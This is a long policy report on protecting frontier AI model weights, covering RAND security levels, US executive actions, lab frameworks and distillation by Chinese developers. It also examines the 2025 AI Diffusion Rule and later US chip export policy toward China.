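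The levels are less exact than they look in the table. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about access to the weights. Some wanted to cut it to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits work because models are large and the text they produce is small. If a limit left 4 megabytes per second of spare capacity, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights could leave in a little over two days. With 40 kilobytes per second to spare, it would take almost eight months, giving a security team far longer to notice. Some considered this an excellent defense that would hardly affect legitimate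 work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

The study was meant to give companies and officials common terms for discussing security, and several later standards and company policies have used its levels. It does not settle which models need which level.

### What the government required and what it advised

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). It stated that foreign governments were almost certainly trying to acquire American advances in AI and adapt them for their own security purposes. The memorandum made it US policy to protect AI companies and universities from foreign spies and to help them protect themselves where necessary.

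The memorandum, which bound government agencies, gave White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities that would help agencies spot threats to American AI. The intelligence office had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Both deadlines fell after Biden left office. The memorandum also told security agencies to publish unclassified guidance on protecting AI systems, which was voluntary for companies.

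One instruction could affect companies directly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques or other proprietary knowledge about powerful AI. The instruction had legal force behind it because the committee's reviews can lead the president to block a deal. But that force applied only to buyers and sellers, so a laboratory with no foreign investor did not have to guard its weights any better.

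Biden went further in Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025, six days before his term ended. He offered companies federal land for frontier AI data centers and attached security conditions to the leases. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites. Companies bidding for one had to submit a security plan covering, among other things, who would have access to the site and its materials. The winners would then have to accept lease terms that required them to:

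- follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which expressly covered model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to cooperate on evaluating the models developed or run there;
- report their investors, and limit the involvement of anyone the two departments objected to on national security grounds.

These duties would have been enforceable as contract terms. They applied only to companies that chose to build on federal land, and the departments could leave out a term if they judged that it did not serve national defense or the public interest. The order left the Commerce Department to choose among existing standards and told the AI Safety Institute to write new guidelines for frontier training. It did not itself name a RAND level or any other fixed standard.

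The departments were supposed to pick the winners by June 30, 2025, and the data centers were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked the order. Its replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land but has no terms on protecting weights. It makes leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations", which are about protecting the base. No company appears to have signed a lease on Biden's terms.

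*President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a White House fact sheet, justified the revocation by objecting to "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements", which had little to do with theft. Biden's order did contain a great deal about clean power and labor standards, but revoking it also removed its security terms.

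On the same day, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which treated theft as a matter for cooperation with companies. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the plan's aim of helping companies "actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders. The plan also proposed high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. Commercial laboratories did not have to use these centers or copy their security.

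Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. A June 2026 order on AI and security took the same approach. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it favored voluntary arrangements and expressly disclaimed any power to require a license to develop or distribute a model.

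Some binding rules came from elsewhere. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but that law does not specify how companies must protect them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights, though each company chooses its own level of security. The most demanding federal conditions applied to data centers abroad, which had to meet security requirements to qualify for certain chip exports under a January 2025 rule. For a time, an overseas buyer of American chips could therefore face stricter federal security requirements than an American AI developer.

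### Security at the laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Because there are few federal requirements, most of what is known about security at the laboratories comes from the companies' own policies. Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. Shortly before the release, Anthropic clarified that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and the company had never promised to stop a state that specifically targeted it. By those definitions, ASL-3 is close to RAND's SL3 but weaker against insiders, and well short of SL4.

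Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It also warned that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. A company pays the full cost of its own security, but a rival with weaker security could still leak an equally dangerous model. This makes Google's position understandable, and it is also the usual argument for a rule that binds all developers.

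Outsiders can do little to check these claims. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded that even the leading American AI data centers were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. This was an informed opinion based on interviews with security specialists and laboratory staff rather than on an inspection. Companies also have good reason to keep detailed audits of their defenses private, because an attacker would learn a lot from them.

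Work on SL5, the highest security level, was still at the design stage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with equipment that lets data through in only one direction. In 2026, a separate project published the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers such facilities. Neither document is evidence that a working SL5 data center existed.

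The public record of theft is short and contains no confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best of its time. In both cases, the weights leaked through people who had been given access. The first was Meta's original Llama, which leaked in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers. The second was a Mistral model that someone at one of the French company's customers posted online in early 2024.

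The best-documented espionage case involved know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In early 2023 a hacker also obtained information about OpenAI's technology by reading employees' discussions on an internal forum. According to the New York Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

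The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A company might also not notice a theft, because it would still have its own copy of the weights.

Ding's case shows that guarding only the weights leaves out much of what a rival would want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion to its study of weights two years earlier, covers training methods and design knowledge. It lists 44 ways of obtaining these, again in nine categories, and proposes another five levels of security. Weights are a very large file that a company can keep in a few places. RAND considers training methods and design knowledge far harder to contain, because an important research idea may exist in code, documents, messages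 and the heads of dozens of employees, any of whom can pass it on in a brief conversation.

### Distillation

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights or its secrets. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, many questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student's weights are new and may be arranged quite differently from the teacher's, but training adjusts them to produce similar answers.

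Developers do this openly with their own models, usually to make a smaller one that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes how the company collected about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to reasoning problems, and used them to train several smaller open models. One with 7 billion parameters then solved 55.5 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition, against 9.3 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The smaller model had already received specialized training in mathematics, and it gained most on that kind of problem, so the result doesn't mean it matched GPT-4o in general.

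Distillation becomes a policy problem when the model being distilled belongs to someone else. American companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and several do not sell to China. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, and that people linked to it had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

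In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told agencies in a memo that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the government would share what it knew with American companies, help them develop defenses and look for ways to hold the groups accountable. Like the Action Plan, the memo offered companies help without imposing new duties on them.

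The numbers come from Anthropic, and American developers benefit commercially if officials see their Chinese competitors as copyists. If the numbers are accurate, the companies copied to very different degrees. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its own small models. They could have helped with particular skills but cannot account for most of what its main models can do. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that 800,000, but at a thousand tokens each they would come to 13 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text in a large pre-training run. Distillation at this scale mostly improves a model after pre-training, so the developer still needs chips to build a capable base model first.

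Distillation lets a Chinese developer get some of the benefit of American computing power without importing or renting any chips. The expensive experiments that taught the teacher model to reason took place in an American data center, and the student model learns from the results. Securing the weights does not prevent this. RAND listed distillation as a threat, and its countermeasures include limits on how much one customer can query a model and software that looks for suspicious patterns of use. Most of its experts agreed that nobody knew how well attacks or defenses specific to AI would work.

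A developer can make distillation slower and more expensive, but could stop it completely only by refusing to sell its models' answers. Stricter identity checks also deter honest customers. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since o1, partly to protect its competitive position, so users have to trust a summary.

### Cost and slower research

The higher security levels are very expensive. RAND says SL4 also demands much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and may require companies to set up their data centers differently. Some SL5 measures would take years. RAND's design for a secure data center has limited connectivity and fixed software, which would frustrate engineers who are used to changing things every day. A laboratory that accepted all this alone could fall behind a less careful competitor, which would defeat the policy's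 purpose if that competitor were Chinese.

RAND's best answer is that few people who work with a model need to copy the whole file. Most need to run or adjust it, and a company can let them do so through a restricted interface that doesn't expose the weights. This is a good reply at SL3, where such interfaces are among the main measures. It is less convincing at SL5, which puts security ahead of keeping the service available. It also doesn't work for research ideas, because scientists who can't discuss their methods with colleagues will probably make slower progress.

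Not every model needs the strictest security. RAND left out models whose weights are not critical to protect and suggested matching security to a model's risks. But if some measures take years to build, a company has to start before it knows whether its future models will be dangerous enough to justify them.

### Power in fewer hands

Strict security could also concentrate the most capable AI in a few rich companies that work closely with the government. Small developers can't afford eight layers of protection, and outside researchers learn less about models kept behind them. Biden's officials evidently saw this danger. In Executive Order 14141, they told the departments to consult the attorney general about competition and to select at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized companies if they received a suitable one. Companies on federal sites would also have had to plan to offer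 spare computing power to start-ups on fair terms.

Theft would be a poor remedy for concentration because the model would go to a foreign agency or a criminal group, not the public. Very few companies can pay for a frontier training run, so security adds to a barrier that is already high. The worry about outside scrutiny is harder to answer. Biden's lease terms partly addressed it through testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, which would have let government evaluators examine models that the public could not. Those terms ended with the rest of the order.

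### Open weights

The other main objection is that guarding weights is pointless if anyone can download a comparable model. RAND partly agrees, since it sees no value in protecting copies of a model after its developer has released it. Barnett says the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, small enough to store cheaply, and argues that no government could verify that every copy of a model had been deleted.

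The strength of this objection depends on the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. If open models are six months behind, a thief gains at most about six months by stealing a closed one. That lead may be worth protecting if models are improving quickly or if the newest can do something dangerous that older ones can't. If the gap closed, the main reason for SL4 or SL5 would be to protect special models that nobody had released.

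Different people also make the decisions about security and publication. The government can urge one laboratory to guard its weights like state secrets while another American company legally posts a similar model online, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 while the chip controls were in force. For Barnett, who asks whether governments could restrain AI at all, theft and publication have much the same result. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because officials would then have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run it.

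## The worldwide rule on chips and model weights of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put chips, large training runs and model weights under a single set of controls. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, created the first control list entry for model weights (4E091), and offered foreign data centers more chips if they met security standards. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

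### What the rule was for

BIS had kept even small numbers of advanced chips out of China because it thought a few could help the Chinese military. The new rule covered large shipments of chips to almost everywhere else. BIS reasoned that limiting the size of foreign clusters would keep the largest training runs in the United States and a few allied countries.

BIS also wanted to close the routes to China through third countries. In 2023 it had extended its license requirements to 43 more countries, but exports to many others still needed no license. BIS thought the risk was even greater for model weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere instantly. It accepted that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when the buyer was a trusted company in an allied country.

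The rule offered companies access to chips in exchange for security measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried this on a smaller scale in the autumn of 2024, when it opened its "validated end user" program to data centers. Under that program, BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State vetted data center operators, and those approved could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The new rule made such approval the main way for companies in most countries to build a very large data center.

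BIS argued that if the most capable models and the biggest clusters spread in stages, officials would have time to study the risks of each generation and developers could work on safeguards before the next one spread. This reason for the rule had little to do with China.

### Three groups of countries

Eighteen allies and partners got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company both located and headquartered in one of these places, or in the United States, could buy chips without a license if it certified that it would neither pass the chips on nor rent them to companies from outside the group to train a model covered by 4E091.

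China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing rules, so BIS would still refuse most sales to them.

All other countries fell into a middle group, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts at about 120 countries. It included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as 17 of the 27 EU members and 19 of the 32 NATO members.

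BIS named two tests for the favored group. A country's government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and local companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. But BIS didn't publish an assessment of any country, so countries left out of the group, such as Poland and Portugal, couldn't tell which test they had failed.

The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located. The German subsidiary of a Polish company could not use the exception for Germany, even though both countries are in the EU single market.

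### The caps

For countries in the middle group, BIS would normally approve licenses until the chips licensed to a country reached a total of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse them. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The cap limited computing power rather than the number of chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country that bought only B200s would have reached its cap after buying about 22,000 of them. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and chips that broke or left the country no longer counted.

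BIS could double the cap for a country whose government promised to protect the chips. It also left small orders outside the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license if the seller shipped directly and notified BIS. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need more than four and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

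The limits look much tidier in H100s than in TPP:

| Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same country, with government assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
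| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS evidently started from round numbers of H100s and converted them. The last four rows apply to companies with a "national" authorization, whose purchases under it did not count toward the country's own cap.

### Authorizations for companies

Any company headquartered outside the embargoed countries could apply for a national authorization, but it needed a separate one for each country where it wanted to build. BIS set the limits for these companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a frontier developer would need. Several companies could each build up to the limit in the same country, so a country could have more than 50,000 H100s. That figure was closer to a ceiling for buyers that had not agreed to the security conditions.

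Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favored places could apply for a "universal" authorization, which covered data centers in every country outside the embargoed group. BIS limited where they could put their computing power:

- no more than 25 percent outside the favored group;
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it;
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

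An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would thus have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as India.

Neither authorization allowed the holder to train a model covered by 4E091 in a middle-group country without BIS's permission. This condition mattered more than the caps, because a data center with 320,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation run in about nine days, and one with 50,000 could do it in 58. The caps would have limited later and larger training runs, but only a ban on use could stop a run just above the threshold. To enforce such a ban, BIS would have had to find out what the chips were being used for, a problem its reporting proposals had not solved.

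### The security standards

Authorized data centers had to meet many conditions, drawn largely from standards the government already used for its own systems. The baseline was FedRAMP High, the federal standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year.

Several conditions protected the weights. An operator had to store them on machines that held no other organization's data. It also had to work out the data rate each connection to the weights needed and cap the connection at that rate. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, tightly reviewed interface. For a file of 810 gigabytes, the size of Llama 3.1's weights, the six-month threshold is about 51 kilobytes per second.

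Other conditions covered buildings and staff. Server rooms could not have windows. Sites needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could enter only with an escort, and former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

Operators also had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, so in practice those that wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips had to give up Huawei's.

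To track chips after the sale, BIS required operators to count them twice a year and report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days. Applicants for a national authorization had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, and BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to a signal from a secure server nearby. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a chip's response reaches the server within two milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip can be no more than about 200 kilometers away.

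The rate limits and restricted interfaces resemble measures RAND recommended the year before. The rule didn't require the isolated networks that RAND reserved for its highest level of security, and FedRAMP High was not designed to stop attacks by the most capable states. The main cybersecurity and staff-vetting conditions were not due to apply until January 15, 2026, so BIS never tested them.

### ECCN 4E091 and the weights of closed models

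The new entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same number Biden had used for reporting. BIS stated that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total, a point its reporting proposal had left open.

Sending such weights to any country required a license, which BIS would normally refuse if the recipient's headquarters were outside the favored group. Companies from the group could use an exception to store weights anywhere but an embargoed country, provided the data center met the main cybersecurity and staff-vetting standards. An American developer could therefore keep its weights in its own secure data center in Singapore, but would normally be refused a license to send them to a Singaporean company.

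BIS put no new restrictions on selling access to the models through an app or a programming interface, so customers could still use them over the internet. BIS hoped this would spread the benefits of AI without spreading the models themselves.

BIS exempted weights that a developer had published. It knew of no open model above the threshold and judged open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. Under the exemption, a company that needed a license to send its weights to a bank in Warsaw could post the same file online, where anyone in Beijing could download it. Few companies would give away such an expensive model to avoid a license application, but the control depended on their commercial interest in keeping the weights private.

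BIS also excluded from the control any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. If matching that open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the effective threshold for closed models would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to advise on the comparison, using several common benchmarks.

This moving threshold partly addresses Sara Hooker's criticism that fixed limits go out of date, but it does not cover capable models trained with less computing power. BIS acknowledged that models below 10^26 had already shown "concerning capabilities", but thought it pointless to control them because copies were stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones.

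### Foreign companies that trained on American chips

BIS also claimed authority over models that foreign companies trained abroad. It extended the foreign direct product rule by treating a data center as a factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product. Weights trained on chips subject to US export controls were therefore subject to the controls too, even if no American had worked on the model and the weights had never entered the United States.

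A Brazilian company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed an American license to copy the weights to its own data center in Chile, and BIS would normally have refused. A French company with a similar model could have used the exception for favored countries. Neither could have avoided the rule by training its model further on Chinese chips, because BIS said that later training made no difference.

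The rule also restricted chip rentals for the first time, though only for the largest training runs. Authorized operators could not rent chips to a company from outside the favored group to train a model covered by 4E091. BIS warned American cloud providers that they might be helping to break the law if they trained such a model for a foreign company's US subsidiary, because the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

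Companies could still rent chips for smaller training runs or to use finished models. A Chinese company could have trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 on rented chips without hitting these limits.

### The objections and the replies

American chip and cloud companies attacked the rule before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it. Oracle executive Ken Glueck warned that it would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Nvidia called it "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. BIS had issued the rule without first asking for public comments, as export control law allows. Its official record lists 67 comments by mid-May, after the decision not to enforce the rule.

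Nvidia also said that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This was mostly wrong, because BIS had extended an existing exception to all countries except those under embargo. The exception let companies export chips not designed or marketed for data centers, including the most powerful gaming cards, without a license.

Lost sales were a more serious concern. The Biden White House replied that most orders were for fewer than 1,700 chips and would not need a license. That exemption helped universities and hospitals, but Nvidia earned much of its money from a few very large customers. A better reply at the time was that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it could probably sell in Texas any chip it couldn't sell in the Gulf. This would be true only while the shortage lasted.

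Microsoft took a narrower position. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to keep the security standards and drop the caps. He argued that customers in middle-group countries would worry about running short of American chips and look to China for a reliable supplier. Under his proposal, access to chips would still have depended on meeting security standards, but the government would have stopped trying to control where the largest clusters were. The proposal also suited Microsoft, which could afford to meet the standards and wanted to build in many of these countries.

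The warning about Huawei was weak in the short run because US controls on equipment and memory limited Huawei's own production, leaving it few chips to sell abroad. The warning was stronger over a longer period, because governments choose suppliers for many years and Chinese factories would improve. A country that expected to reach its cap in 2026 would have had good reason to start talking to Huawei in 2025.

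Partner governments objected to the ranking of countries. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said on the day of the announcement that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also complained. Poland was buying billions of dollars' worth of American weapons, yet the rule allowed it fewer chips than Ireland, which isn't a NATO member.

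BIS answered that the middle group could get more chips. A government could double its cap by giving assurances, and a company could apply for a national authorization. These were real concessions, but BIS had not said how a country could join the favored group. It was also unclear how much an authorization depended on the applicant's government. Under one part of the rule, Washington "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a company, while another part required an agreement between the two governments.

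Anthropic, an American company that sells access to its models but not chips, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. It asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit on unlicensed orders, which smugglers might exploit by buying through many small companies. BIS had tried to prevent this by adding up the purchases of all companies with the same ultimate parent, but that would have worked only if it could find out who really owned each buyer.

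### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. The agency said the rule would have held back American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS also promised to publish a formal rescission and later a replacement. The government's regulatory agenda for 2025 listed the rescission as a planned action.

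BIS did not publish the rescission for another 18 months, and the rule's text stayed in the regulations. In July 2025, CustomsMobile's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025), an unofficial copy, still included the list of favored countries, followed by an empty heading for countries that had earned a doubled cap. In late August 2026, the same site still showed the security standards, in *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, and instructions for license applicants on calculating computing power under the country caps.

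In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed its policy on some chip sales to China by amending a paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had said it would not enforce.

Because a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it, cautious companies had to consider that officials might change their minds. It was also not always clear which older requirements still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 license requirement for countries such as Saudi Arabia with a worldwide one, so companies that ignored the new text could not simply go back to the old requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes similar confusion about parts of the rule that had only written down BIS's earlier guidance.

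The control on weights was also still on the list in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two released models through a directive to a single developer. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses this episode to show how quickly allied countries can lose access to American AI.

BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting chips abroad. BIS eliminated the country caps, 4E091 and several license exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts. One is an exception that lets private companies in most countries receive chips to develop, assemble or store them, so that a server factory in Mexico doesn't need a license for every delivery. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

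## Chip sales as a matter of trade policy, January 2025 to mid-2026

The second Trump administration did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it kept the older chip controls on China and continued to bar Nvidia's newest chips. Biden's officials had tried to hold back Chinese AI and weapons research by refusing licenses, while Trump's officials came to treat access to older American chips as something they could trade for minerals or charge for. They argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese companies from switching to Huawei.

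### The H20, April to August 2025

At first the administration was stricter than Biden had been. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a license for China. The chip's processing power was under the published limits, so officials based the restriction on memory speed and links to other chips, which the 2023 test did not cover. They said H20s might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplies it no longer expected to use.

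Trade talks with China followed in Geneva and London. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Trump's team insisted throughout that the H20 was not up for discussion. On July 14, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license the chip, and AMD received a similar promise for its MI308. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". The United States had also lifted controls on chip design software, and China was to allow more sales of rare earth minerals in return.

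Bessent's remark weakened the security case for the control, because it is hard to explain why a chip too dangerous to sell in April became acceptable once China agreed to ship minerals. Officials could still defend the trade on security grounds, since American factories need Chinese rare earths for the magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles, and a shortage might have done more harm than H20 sales. But China also learned, as it had with ZTE in 2018, that it could bargain away an export control.

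In August the administration set the price of allowing these sales at 15 percent of the revenue, which Nvidia and AMD would give to the government. Nvidia told investors that the arrangement had not appeared in any regulation. The payments would not make the chips less useful to an army, so they had no obvious connection to the risk that the license was supposed to control.

Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing possible security flaws, and Nvidia halted production. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Roller Coaster for China AI Chips Takes a New Turn* reports that people in Washington couldn't tell whether the concern was real or a negotiating tactic. Nvidia was already hoping to sell China a better chip. Trump had said he would approve a version of its newer Blackwell chip that was 30 to 50 percent worse than the best one. But his administration never agreed to Blackwell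 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Exports in the AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan came out on July 23, nine days after Nvidia's H20 announcement. It told the Commerce Department to collect proposals from industry for "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications, and to help sell them to allies and partners. The AI Diffusion Rule had capped exports to most of these countries. The plan treated foreign data centers full of American chips as a gain for the United States, because they might otherwise be filled with Chinese chips.

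On China, the plan still called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. It proposed exploring ways for chips to verify their own location and working more closely with the intelligence agencies against smuggling. It also proposed controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because the existing rules mainly covered complete machines. Allies that didn't match American controls might face tariffs or a wider foreign direct product rule. The plan did not specify how far behind the best American chips a product had to be before officials would let China buy it.

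### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule to close a gap in the Entity List, which had not covered the unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies. The rule extended a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company that was at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. Their shares were added together, so in an example from the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another fell under the rule. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a buyer had to find out how much it owned or apply for a license.

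The rule depends on ownership rather than control, so it would not cover a business that a listed company ran through the board while holding 49 percent. It also would not have covered Honor after Huawei sold it in 2020.

In October, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce on October 30, and each side suspended its new restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that the pause would spare exporters only 245 license applications. Most of the work of complying with the rule would have been finding out who owned each customer. The bureau wrote the restrictions back into the regulations with a start date of November 10, 2026, so they would return automatically unless it acted again.

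On September 24, 2026, Bessent announced that the truce would run for another two months, and on November 9 BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, through January 10, 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the rule did not change. BIS gave no substantive reason for the delay, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the new date matches the end of the truce, so the rule's return depended on negotiations over minerals.

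### The H200 and the rule of January 15, 2026

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had played down the H20 in July as Nvidia's fourth-best chip, but the H200 was its second best. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, and therefore almost seven times the H20's TPP, and its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

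The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. For sales to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application and may still refuse it. The new policy covers chips below two limits, which BIS evidently chose to admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

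| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | Under 21,000 | Under 6,500 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 |

An exporter also has to meet conditions on American supply, volume, customers and testing.

**American supply.** The exporter must show that selling to China won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Sales of the H200 to China could take that capacity because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. The exporter knows its own orders, but would find it much harder to prove what TSMC could have made for other companies.

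For each product, the total computing power an exporter sends to China can be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS also limited the policy to products already on sale in the United States. These two conditions would prevent Nvidia from using the policy to export another chip designed only for China, like the H20, because it would have no American sales.

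The chips can't go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer has to screen anyone who rents them. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other countries or territories. A cloud company that buys the chips needs BIS's approval to transfer model weights trained on them to users not listed in the license application. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, but its staff need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data center in China, so a Chinese company that breaks these terms would probably be hard to catch.

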